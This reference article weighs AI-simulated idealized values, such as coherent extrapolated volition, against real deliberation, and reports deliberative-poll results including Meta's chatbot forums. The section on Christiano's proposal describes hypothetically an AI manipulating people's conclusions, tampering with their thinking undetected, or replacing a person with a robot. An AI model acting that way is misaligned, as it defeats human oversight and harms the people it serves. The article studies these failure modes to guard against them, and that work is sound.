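# Letting people do the reflecting: deliberation and crowd judgment as alternatives to AI-simulated idealized values

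## What does it mean for people, rather than an AI, to do the reflecting?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. This requires a source for those values, and developers mostly use what people currently say or choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, paid workers compare a model's possible answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. An old question in the field is whether an AI should follow people's current opinions or the opinions they would reach if they learned more and thought for longer.

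People's current opinions can rest on simple mistakes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him.

Opinions also shift with things that ought not to matter. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a long line of psychological research on framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose, and on anchoring, in which a number people happen to have seen pulls their estimates towards it. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, and that these preferences change with time and context.

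### Idealization, and an AI that carries it out

Idealized values are the values people would hold with better information, reasoning and reflection. Philosophers used the idea long before anyone applied it to AI. On one popular view, which *On the limits of idealized values* calls "idealizing subjectivism", what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. In AI alignment, the idea becomes a proposal to build AI that follows people's idealized values instead of their current ones.

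That leaves open who does the idealizing. In simulated idealization, an AI predicts or computes where people's reflection would lead, and the people do none of the reflecting. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky put forward as the first goal for a future AI far more capable than humans. Roughly, such an AI would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further together.

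Each clause corrects a different defect. Knowing more would lead Fred to choose box B instead of box A. Thinking faster helps someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. For the clause about the people we wish we were, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so his extrapolated wishes do not include the killing. The last clause accounts for the fact that people form their values among other people, which a prediction of Fred thinking alone in a padded cell would miss.

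The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as needed, then estimate what that person would think after gaining the missing knowledge, thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky wanted the answer to be a matter of simple fact that a good enough reasoner could approximate. The AI would then look for agreement among the billions of results. It would weigh the strength and consistency of wishes as well as their number, so a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and self-contradictory wish of 60%. Where the extrapolated wishes failed to converge, it would leave the options open and wait for people to decide.

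Yudkowsky has since become more cautious about when to attempt this. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later account of the proposal on an alignment reference site, describes CEV as too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI, but a possible one for the second, after a more limited system has removed the most urgent dangers.

### A worked case: advice about abortion

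Suppose a user tells an AI model that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what she should do. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put this case to a sample of Americans, who disagreed about what a good answer would attend to. Some wanted the model to encourage her to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda. Others wanted it to help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience.

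If the developer skips the participants and asks an AI what this divided public would conclude after reflection, the AI first has to settle several things, including what information the imagined public receives. Medical facts go in, but the AI must also decide whether to include testimony from women who ended a pregnancy and from women who decided against it, and in what proportions. Such accounts both inform people and move them, so the proportions could well change the outcome.

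The AI also has to work out which arguments would persuade people. An argument can change someone's mind because it is a good one or because of how the speaker phrased it, so an AI that counted every change of mind would be predicting the effects of propaganda along with those of reflection. To decide which changes to leave out, it needs a standard for telling good reasons from bad ones, and much of the disagreement about abortion is over what that standard should be.

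An AI would have to decide how to treat the teaching of the girl's church. In the story about Steve, Fred also believes that he may one day become a being of pure energy, and Yudkowsky treats this as a myth that Fred will see through as he learns more. An AI that treated religious teaching as the same kind of myth would predict that many believers would drift towards the first kind of answer. An AI that took faith to be part of the person a believer wishes to be would predict that they would hold to the second, even if both AIs had the same data about believers. Either AI would report its result as what the public would conclude, and a reader could not tell whether the report was a correct forecast or the AI's own moral verdict.

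In response to a version of this problem, Yudkowsky argued that the AI takes its idea of wisdom from the person's own judgment of what is wiser, because it has nowhere else to find one. It starts from that judgment, works out what a slightly wiser version of the person would count as wiser still, and continues from there. This rules out the crudest failure, in which the AI's designers write in their favourite morality and call the output humanity's. It helps less when a person's own standards conflict, or when the outcome depends on the path the reflection takes.

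Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper might work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer would vary wildly with how the helper explained the circle, Arbital advises falling back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose from all three at once. That is reasonable for pizza, but for abortion advice, falling back on what people would choose today means giving up on idealization for the kind of question that prompted it. Arbital also acknowledges that even terms like "know more" seem "complicated and value-laden".

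To infer what people really want from what they do, an AI must separate their aims from their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, show that observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations is not always enough to do this. The hypothesis that people systematically act against their own preferences can fit the evidence as well as the hypothesis that they try to satisfy them. Some assumption about what counts as an error has to come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky had in mind much richer evidence than behaviour, possibly a complete readout of a person's brain. That might help separate aims from errors, but nobody has such evidence about a public.

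Models already in use face a milder form of the problem. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including where people disagree about morals. According to a commentary on the legal and security site Lawfare, Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate, and Anthropic admits that its framework is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions. A model that follows this guidance does not claim to say what the public would conclude on reflection, but it still has to judge what a balanced answer to the girl would contain.

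### Actual reflection

The alternative is for real people to reflect, alone or together, and for someone to record what they conclude. A considered judgment is a view that a person holds after getting balanced information and weighing opposing reasons. Researchers have tried three main ways of producing such judgments.

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, receives balanced information, discusses the issue, and then answers the survey again. The second set of answers is an estimate of what the wider public would think if everyone had the same opportunity.

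To judge which values are wiser, participants in a crowd first describe what they attend to when they make a choice that matters to them. They then judge which of two such descriptions is the wiser guide in a given situation. Klingefjord and colleagues combine these judgments into a network called the moral graph. They propose it as an alignment target, which is the data or document that defines what developers train an AI to do.

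In an AI-mediated discussion, a language model drafts statements meant to express what a group of people can agree on. Members judge the drafts, and can criticise them, before any statement counts as the group's.

Two of these procedures use an AI. A chatbot interviews the participants whose descriptions go into the moral graph, and the AI mediator writes the statements its group votes on. So we can't tell actual reflection from simulated idealization by checking whether an AI is involved.

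Actual reflection also differs from polling, which adds up the opinions people already have. A pollster who asks a thousand people how an AI should answer the girl learns how many favour each answer. Nobody in the sample has to learn anything or hear from anyone who disagrees, and if a third of them have misunderstood the question, their answers are counted anyway. Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging people's values, or picking the most popular ones, for two reasons. First, values depend on circumstances, so averaging the values of a single person in a city and a parent of a large family in a small town loses the knowledge of which value is useful where. Second, people's values improve as they run into new situations and notice what they had overlooked, and averaging cuts off that learning.

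Klingefjord and colleagues give examples from an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public submitted statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues picked these to support their argument, so the examples aren't a fair sample of the experiment, but they show how little a vote for a statement may reveal about the voter's reasons.

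A deliberative poll counts answers, as an ordinary poll does, but the answers are considered judgments from people who have had the chance to change their minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI affects to negotiate the standards it follows, instead of having it follow a sum of everyone's preferences. Such a negotiation doesn't require reflection, because two sides can reach agreement without either reconsidering its views.

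### Who settles the question

Normative authority is the standing to settle which values an AI should follow. It is distinct from accuracy. An exit poll may correctly name the winner of an election, but the votes put the winner in office. Normative authority also doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority", meaning that he would feel no duty to change his opinions to match it. The AI would still act on the result, so CEV would have normative authority in the sense used here.

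The following working test is this reference's own, and none of the works above proposes it. Human reflection has normative authority over an AI's values, as opposed to lending its name to a decision that the AI made, when three conditions hold:

1. People who reflected reach the verdict.
2. Those people can reject what an AI proposes.
3. A different AI in the same role would not change the result.

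In the abortion case, the first condition requires that actual people considered how an AI should answer the girl, and that the answer on record is the one they reached. The second requires that participants can reject a text outright, not just pick the least bad version, if a chatbot has misdescribed their values or a mediator's draft leaves out their objection. The third is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so the evidence for it has to come from repeating the procedure with another model. Small differences in wording would not matter, but if one model's groups told the girl to decide for herself and another's sent her to her elders, the choice of model would be partly determining the answer. The test covers only who decides, so people can meet all three conditions and still reach a bad verdict.

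An ordinary poll without any AI trivially passes the second and third conditions but fails the first, since nobody reflected. CEV fails the first by design, since an AI does the reflecting. Yudkowsky considered giving the power to reject to a "Last Judge", a single person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. He expected direct voting to take over once people had grown wise enough for it. Until then, he thought, it would hurt humanity if the system argued with people or even displayed its reasoning, but people who cannot see the reasoning are poorly placed to reject the outcome.

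The third condition is the only one CEV might meet. If there is a simple fact about what people would conclude, two competent AIs should report the same conclusion, and replacing one with the other would change nothing. But Yudkowsky did not count on this. He allowed that different reasonable starting definitions of what people want might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he was content with any that turned out to be a nice place to live.

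## Why might actual reflection count for more than a prediction of it?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, began with a form of simulated idealization and later moved to actual reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defines a goal for an AI through an imaginary process in which a person with an extremely powerful computer reflects for a very long time and settles on a number. The AI acts to make that number as high as possible. Nobody runs the process, so the AI has to reason about what it would produce. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling an AI.

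### Defining values by what people do conclude

Christiano later gave two reasons for changing his approach. An AI might be capable enough to take power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The imagined people would also live in conditions unlike anyone's real life, so they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In an online comment he proposed defining values as what people actually conclude in the real world and avoiding "would have" definitions altogether, including what people would have said if they had stayed safe.

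Having people do the reflecting gives the AI a larger role, because it operates alongside them. It has to protect them from others who have powerful AI, avoid interfering with their thinking, and provide the help that the imaginary computer provided.

Christiano immediately rejected the simplest version, in which values are whatever people end up concluding. An AI with that goal can succeed by changing what people conclude, which is often easier than changing the world to suit their conclusions. For example, an AI might get credit for answering the Christian girl who is considering an abortion in the way the public, after reflecting, thinks it should. It would then earn as much credit by talking the public into liking its present answer as by finding a better one. The definition doesn't count this as a failure, because a conclusion the AI talked people into is still a conclusion. At the extreme,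 the AI could kill someone and replace them with a robot accomplice.

His repair relies on things people can judge without being wise. Someone may have no idea what a good future looks like, or whether they will still be safe in five hours. They still know that over the next hour they don't want to break their neck, and that they want a hamburger if they ask for one. Christiano uses these short-range preferences to protect the slower process by which people work out what they want in the long run. The calculation has three steps:

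1. For each short period, such as an hour, people look at the person they became and estimate how much of their value disappeared when that person replaced the earlier one. The scale runs from 0% (nothing lost) to 100% (everything lost).
2. Eventually, once people understand far more than the original AI did, they score how things turned out. A barren universe gets 0%, and a universe used in the best possible way gets 100%.
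3. The value of the whole history is the final score multiplied by the share of value that survived each period.

If F is the final score and L₁ to Lₙ are the losses in each period, the formula is:

U = F × (1 − L₁) × (1 − L₂) × … × (1 − Lₙ)

If a person keeps 99.9% of their value in each of 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and the final score is 100%, the product of all the scores is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the AI replaces the person with its robot in one of those hours, that hour scores zero and the product becomes zero, whatever the robot says afterwards. The average hourly score would fall only from 99.9% to 99.8%, so an AI that maximized the average would have little reason not to make the swap. This is why Christiano rejected simply adding up the scores over time.

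Small losses also compound quickly when the hourly ratings are multiplied. If people kept 99.9% of their value each hour, less than 0.02% would be left after a year. To keep 99% over ten years, they could lose no more than about one part in nine million per hour on average, and nobody can rate themselves that finely. Christiano expected most hourly losses to be exceptionally small. He said his way of combining the numbers had many problems, though he thought the direction was promising.

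I think it is harder to decide what should count as a loss. Suppose a woman starts out sure that the AI should encourage the girl to decide for herself, but after a month of hearing from other people, she thinks it should send the girl to someone older and wiser. If her earlier self rates this change as a loss, the formula penalizes the reflection it is meant to protect. If her earlier self accepts such changes, the formula would also allow the same change when a skilled propagandist caused it. So the ratings guard well against violence and replacement, but less well against persuasion.

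### Keeping up with the AI

A reader of the comment raised a related worry that the AI might make many small changes to people's thinking, each too slight to notice, until the final judges were happy with something easy to provide. Christiano answered that tampering large enough to corrupt the final judgment should score about zero at the time, because the corrupted person no longer has any connection to what the earlier person valued.

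As Christiano himself said, this answer works only if the people who oversee each short period, with whatever help they have, keep up with what the AI knows. If the AI understands that a certain conversation will change someone's politics within a year, the overseers need to understand that too. They only have to detect interference, so they don't need a theory of what people really want. Even so, Christiano called meeting this condition "the meat of the safety problem" and said he spent almost all of his time on it.

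*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano and colleagues, 2021) describes research on getting an AI to answer questions honestly about things it knows and its overseers don't, which is part of this condition. It also reworks the proposal as a chain of delegation, which it compares to a bucket brigade. From the possible versions of themselves a day from now, a person picks the one they would most like to decide for them. That successor picks the next, and so on until a distant successor understands enough to judge what the AI should do today. Small errors at each handover could send the process off course, but people who grow and change their minds without any AI run the same risk.

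The chain still requires prediction, because the AI has to act before the successors exist and must estimate what they would say. However, the estimate can be very rough. The AI has to keep people safe, gather influence on their behalf, and use it as they wish once they have worked out what they want, and it can do this without knowing how they will eventually answer moral questions. If it is wrong about their future values, people can still correct it, whereas simulated idealization treats the forecast as the final answer, whatever people later conclude.

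One critic told Christiano that an AI that can't determine someone's values on reflection seems incompetent, and is probably incompetent at other things too. I don't find this a persuasive objection to waiting, because a competent adviser can be unsure what a client will want in ten years and still avoid closing off the client's options. But waiting only works under assumptions that Christiano and colleagues spell out: it must be fairly easy to keep people safe while their AI competes for influence, and people must be content with a future in which AI mostly does the basics until they decide.

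Christiano also objects to replacing reflection because he thinks people should choose when and how AI enters the process, a reason that has little to do with forecasting. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion thread about ARC's research, he wrote that the kind of alignment he works on "isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect", and argued that people should not have to accept whatever a rush to deploy AI does to their values. He added that every proposal he had seen for replacing moral deliberation seemed really bad to him.

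### The case for simulation

Speed is the most obvious advantage of simulation. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano suggested that people could leave economic and military competition to their AI systems while they worked out what they want, which he imagined might take ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation. When a commenter pointed out how slow biological humans are, he conceded that this much time might not be realistic. How to answer the girl is an even more urgent question, since people are already asking AI models for this kind of advice.

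A simulation could also include arguments that no living person has encountered. *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally, which might require concepts that humans don't have yet. Real people might develop those concepts over generations, but a fast enough simulation could produce them in time for an urgent decision.

Real groups also reason badly for reasons unrelated to AI. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that people think and speak largely to signal intelligence, loyalty or wealth, so standards of good reasoning can drift at random, as clothing fashions do. Dai guessed that bad deliberation would destroy more than half of the potential value of the future. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. Nobody has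 measured these losses, but even Christiano's figures are large, and he thought the problem comparable in importance to AI alignment.

Dai also suspected that people reason as well as they do only because competition punishes those who reason badly. If so, sheltering people from competition while they reflect could make their reflection worse. Christiano agreed that competition is an important check on deliberation and that losing it is scary.

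A simulation could leave out the status-seeking, but many people hold their religious and political views partly out of loyalty to a community. The simulation's designers would have to decide whether to leave out that loyalty too, which is the same kind of value judgment as deciding how to treat the teaching of the girl's church.

The last advantage of hypothetical reflection is isolation. Replying to Christiano's comment about defining values by actual conclusions, a critic argued that a designer can define hypothetical reflection as a process that the AI can't influence. The AI might predict its outcome badly at first, but it would correct itself as it computed the outcome more precisely. Actual reflection lacks this protection because the AI has to act before people have finished thinking, based on their conclusions so far, and its actions shape the people who will later judge it.

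I think the critic is right about this, and Christiano concedes most of the point. He had called the loss of isolation the most important complication of his proposal, and he included hourly ratings to manage it. The critic granted that hypothetical reflection may be harder to set up, because someone first has to define what a faithful imitation of a person is. A period of stable actual reflection might give people time to work out that definition.

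Isolating the imagined people may also fail to keep the AI from influencing them. In a discussion of hypothetical definitions of this kind, another critic noted that if these people try to anticipate the AI that will act on their answer, its character can affect what they say even without contact. They might end up defining a goal that is easy for it to maximize. The critic thought this a strong argument against the whole approach.

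The two approaches might eventually become hard to tell apart. Christiano expected most people to move to emulations, software copies of their minds, partly because they could think faster. He still counted this as actual reflection. People who chose to continue life as emulations would be doing the reflecting themselves, unlike people whom an AI had modelled without their involvement. Real people might therefore later gain the speed that is now an advantage of simulation.

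### When the order of arguments changes the answer

Reflection is path-dependent if the same people, given the same information in a different order, would reach different conclusions. In his 2021 essay *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that even full information would remove path-dependence. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. A reader who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. If what is valuable for her depends on what she would value after ideal reflection, someone has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, without any independent truth about her values to guide the decision.

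One response to manipulation is to compare many paths a person's thinking could take. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, this person decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Hourly ratings would miss the manipulation because nothing looked wrong at any point. But in advance, the person would not have cared which of many advertisements they saw, and almost all the versions of them who saw a different one think a world full of paperclips is pretty bad. The AI can therefore treat the unusual conclusion as suspect without knowing how the manipulation worked.

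The conclusion that most paths of reflection lead to can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe people who can reason normally only in an atmosphere close to the one they evolved in. Most other mixtures of gases would slowly drive them mad, so averaging over many possible atmospheres would count madness as the correct result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues would fix this by letting the AI favour the conditions most like those humans are adapted to. This seems sensible for air, but it is much less clear which order of moral arguments is the natural one. Dai made the point more generally in an older discussion, writing that even if most orders of argument led people to the same conclusion, that might be an accident of how human minds work, and the conclusion might horrify us now.

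I think path-dependence is a bigger problem for simulated reflection than for actual reflection, although it makes actual reflection easier to manipulate. Simulated idealization is meant to find out what people would conclude. If the answer depends on whether the imagined public hears first from women who regret an abortion or from women who don't, even a perfectly accurate AI would have to choose among several conclusions. An AI could usefully simulate every order and show how much the conclusions vary, which no real group can do. But getting one answer from them would still require a rule for weighing the paths, and choosing that rule is a value judgment.

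Actual reflection can count even if there is no single answer to discover. If people reach a verdict and have the chance to reject it, the verdict is theirs, just as an election result belongs to the voters even if a different campaign might have changed it. But people can't unhear an argument, so whoever chooses the order of the arguments has power over the outcome and may leave no trace of using it. If an AI chooses the order, the procedure may fail the condition that using a different AI would not change the result. The best available check is to give separate groups the same material in different orders and see whether they agree.

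Carlsmith's own conclusion gives forecasts a smaller but still useful role. He treats the people he might become as candidate advisers whom he can trust to different degrees, not as authorities. When a friend was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, because what he would become is just another fact to which he must choose a response. An AI's forecast of a public's considered views could work in the same way, as evidence that people examine and may reject, but only if the AI shows them the forecast before anyone acts on it.

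Real reflection doesn't escape Carlsmith's doubts entirely, since a person who has finished reflecting can still wonder whether they went wrong. In a reply to the essay, one reader argued that the risk varies from person to person. People who are unsure of their values have much to gain from following a reflection procedure wherever it leads. People with firm convictions could lose something they think is worth fighting for, so they might reasonably prefer a cautious procedure that is unlikely to change them much. Carlsmith thought such caution might be reasonable for nearly everyone. A devout believer and someone who has never thought about abortion could choose different amounts of reflection. People who actually reflect can make that choice themselves and stop when they want to, but an AI that simulates a whole public has to make it for everyone.

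## How does a deliberative poll turn raw opinions into considered ones?

The deliberative poll is the oldest of the three ways of recording actual reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, developed it in the late 1980s. According to the online publication Democracy Technologies, organizers have since used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. It played a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia. In 2017, South Korea's government used a similar process to help decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors.

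In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) attribute the weakness of ordinary public opinion to incentives. A voter's opinion is one among millions, so studying an issue closely will almost never change what the government does. Political scientists call the result rational ignorance, and voters have little incentive to weigh arguments for the same reason. People also discuss politics mostly with others who share their views. Deliberative polls therefore concentrate the effort in a few hundred people, giving up mass participation for deeper reflection.

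### The six steps

America in One Room, a poll that Fishkin's team ran in Dallas over four days in September 2019, followed the full procedure.

The poll began with a random sample, because an open meeting would mostly attract people with strong views and free time. A research organization at the University of Chicago recruited 526 registered voters from around the country, and 523 of them finished. The sample was stratified so that the main groups in the population appeared in about the right proportions.

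Participants then rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) in a first survey, before they saw any material or discussed anything. This record of their raw opinions was needed to tell later what the event had changed.

A written briefing set out the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. It was meant to fill gaps in what people knew and to balance the one-sided information they get from news they find agreeable. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan advisory committee checked the text.

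The organizers assigned people at random to small groups, averaging about 13 members, so that participants would meet people they disagreed with. Trained moderators worked through the competing arguments, asked for more, and kept their own views to themselves. The groups discussed the issues because reading alone seems not to be enough. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls that tested the parts separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

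Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. This lets participants fill gaps in the briefing and hear experts challenge each other's claims.

Finally, participants answered the same questions again in a confidential survey. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies, which are also mini-publics (small groups, chosen by lot, that deliberate for the population), usually try to agree on a recommendation. Participants in a deliberative poll neither seek agreement nor vote by show of hands, so they have less reason to go along with their group.

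### How to measure an effect

Comparing average opinion before and after deliberation can hide most of the changes in individual opinions. Suppose 100 people deliberate and 50 of them initially favour a proposal. If 20 supporters turn against it and 20 opponents come to support it, support is still 50%. The net change is zero, but the gross change is 40 people. Researchers can see the gross change only because they survey the same people twice.

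Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the event. In another invented example, support among the deliberators rises from 40% to 55%. A control group answers both surveys but gets no briefing and joins no discussion, and its support rises from 40% to 46%, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of deliberation is the difference between the two changes:

(55 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 9 percentage points

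Subtracting the control group's change in opinion from the deliberators' change also removes the effect of answering a survey twice, since the first survey may prompt people to think a question over. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the deliberation.

### How far opinions moved

The changes in Dallas were large. Among Republicans, support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. Support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions in the 844-person control group barely changed.

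Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized between the parties. On 20 of these, the parties moved significantly closer together, or onto the same side, compared with the control group. Democrats' feelings towards the other party also warmed by about 13 points on a rating scale, and Republicans' by about 14.

People who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. This alone is weak evidence, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the difference from the control group was also significant on all 26.

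Of these polls, the Community Forums that Meta, the owner of Facebook, ran with Stanford have come closest to setting the behaviour of AI. The 2022 forum was about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's term for shared virtual spaces, and the October 2023 forum was about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed 38 proposals online, with a control group of 1,108.

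Opinion shifted clearly against the proposal that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service even without telling them. The last two columns show changes in the average rating on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Country | In favour before | In favour after | Change among deliberators | Change minus the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 41.6% | 30.2% | −1.06 | −1.15 |
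| Germany | 33.7% | 24.7% | −0.91 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Spain | 44.9% | 37.9% | −0.70 | −0.49 |
| United States | 43.7% | 34.0% | −0.97 | −0.60 |

In the German row, about half of the fall among deliberators also occurred among Germans who never deliberated. Without this control group, the fall would look as solid as the American one.

On other questions the countries moved apart. The share of Spanish participants who wanted chatbots to be humanlike rose from 38% to 54%, while in Germany it fell from 42% to 40%. More than 70% in every country ended up wanting chatbots to offer only friendly companionship, not romance, but most had wanted that at the start.

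After subtracting the control group's changes, Chang and colleagues found significant effects on seven of 38 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the US. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two per country, so the American total is not far above chance. The Stanford team argues that unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair, but the two surveys can't distinguish a person who tested an opinion from one who wasn't paying attention.

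Participants were also less typical than a random sample would be. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels, of whom a third said they were interested and under a tenth eventually deliberated. Weighting made the sample match each country on characteristics such as age, gender and education, but it can't correct for participants' willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

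In Germany, the deliberators' opinions at the start differed significantly from the control group's on 13 proposals. Five of the eight German effects were on those proposals, and in all five the gap shrank. Chance differences in a first survey tend to shrink in the second even without deliberation, so part of the German result may be a statistical artefact.

Meta did not bind itself to the results. Its governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that the forums were meant to generate feedback on the principles people want AI to reflect. A third forum, in October 2024, considered how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should interact with users (Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2025, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

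### Whether people end up closer together

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push people further in the direction they already lean, which he calls the law of group polarization. He says this happens because members of a group that leans one way mostly hear arguments for that side, and because they adjust their views to match those around them. If this also happens in deliberative polls, the second survey may measure group pressure rather than reflection.

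Fishkin and colleagues reply that the design weakens both causes. The briefing and the moderators supply arguments the group might not have thought of, and the confidential survey lets people disagree with their group without anyone knowing. The narrowing of party differences in Dallas supports them, as does *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which found that the average gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale across four US deliberative polls.

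But the gap between the parties can narrow without everyone becoming more moderate. Democrats in Dallas already opposed taking fewer refugees, and after deliberating they opposed it more strongly. The gap on that question narrowed only because Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction.

In January 2026, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues published a broader test in *Beyond Polarization*, reanalysing three large online polls: Meta's 2022 forum, with 6,342 participants in 32 countries; its 2023 forum; and Shaping Our Future, a 617-participant event run with 38 US colleges and universities in 2021. They measured disagreement on each question by the variance of the answers, which is larger when opinions are more spread out.

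In the 2022 forum, disagreement rose on 28 of 71 questions (39%) and fell on the other 43. In 2023 it rose on 4 of 44 (9%). In the control groups it rose on 2 questions in 2022 and 1 in 2023, so answering the same survey again brought people slightly closer together. Deliberators converged less than the control group in 2022, when variance on a typical question fell by 4.0% among deliberators and 6.8% in the control group. They converged more in 2023, by 9.3% against 5.8%.

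Sunstein's law would predict rising disagreement more often than these results show, at least where opinion starts out divided. But the results don't show that discussion reliably brings agreement either. A review of eighty studies, which Goyal and colleagues cite, found that roughly as many reported more polarization as reported less. This need not be a failure if the aim is to record considered judgments, because people who understand an issue better may discover that they disagree about it more than they thought.

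Goyal and colleagues also checked whether people with extreme opinions moved towards the average. Some of this happens in any repeated survey, because a person who ticks 10 one day may tick 8 another day for no particular reason. Their measure is zero when people's starting positions are unrelated to which way they move, and even random answers would score about 0.71. Deliberators scored 0.591 in 2022, against 0.582 for the control group, and 0.564 in 2023, against 0.526. So deliberators' extreme views moderated only slightly more than those of people who just took the survey twice.

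Deliberation most clearly changed who agreed with whom. Goyal and colleagues compared how people ranked on each question, from most opposed to most in favour, before and after the event. Their figures imply that in 2022 any two people kept the same order about 65% of the time in the control group and about 62% of the time among deliberators. In 2023 the shares were about 69% and 66%. The difference is small but appeared on over 90% of questions in both forums.

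Goyal and colleagues take this reshuffling as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of moving together. But random answers would also reshuffle people, so reshuffling alone doesn't show that anyone reflected. In the control groups, more than a third of pairs swapped places without any deliberation, which suggests that many of the opinions ordinary polls record are not very settled.

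### Better, or only different

Hewitt and colleagues give reasons to treat these changes as improvements. Participants learn facts and hear objections they would otherwise miss, and those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept. The procedure also doesn't favour one side in advance, so people can approve of it without first agreeing on the right outcome.

Participants learn some facts. Chang and colleagues asked five factual questions before and after the chatbot forum. German, Spanish and American participants improved on all five, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Brazilians improved on four and did slightly worse on the other. The share who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes things up rose from 40% to 60% in Germany and from 34% to 50% in the US.

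These gains started from a low base, and the briefing contained the answers. Even after the event, only 24% of Americans and 21% of Spaniards correctly identified the kind of data developers use to train language models, so many participants were still judging chatbots without knowing basic facts about how they work. Chang and colleagues also do not compare the gains with the control group's.

People can also learn a fact without changing their opinion. To find out what changed people's opinions, Goyal and colleagues studied the Shaping Our Future transcripts, in which participants discussed proposals such as electing the president by popular vote. A language model scored 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. Groups whose average score was one point higher shifted 1.60 points further towards the proposal on the 0–10 scale.

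That could mean that people who were already changing their minds said so. To check this, Goyal and colleagues looked only at those who said nothing on a given proposal, 28.4% of a group on average. These participants' opinions still shifted by 1.19 points. The poll had no control group, and Goyal and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect, but people do seem to have been influenced by what they heard.

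The link was stronger in groups that justified their positions more, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as the adoption of well-reasoned arguments. But the model scored justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point", so a moving story would score well even if it was unrepresentative. Whether a statement contributed anything new made no detectable difference. The evidence is equally consistent with people being persuaded by good reasons or by vivid ones.

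This problem arose earlier for simulated idealization, where an AI would need a standard for telling reflection from propaganda. A deliberative poll leaves that judgment to its participants without supplying a standard, but they can at least ask an expert whether a striking story is typical.

Another test is whether people keep their new opinions. PolicyEd, an educational site, asks students why the Dallas participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Fishkin and colleagues, however, report that some effects faded but that the participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the control group's more than a year later.

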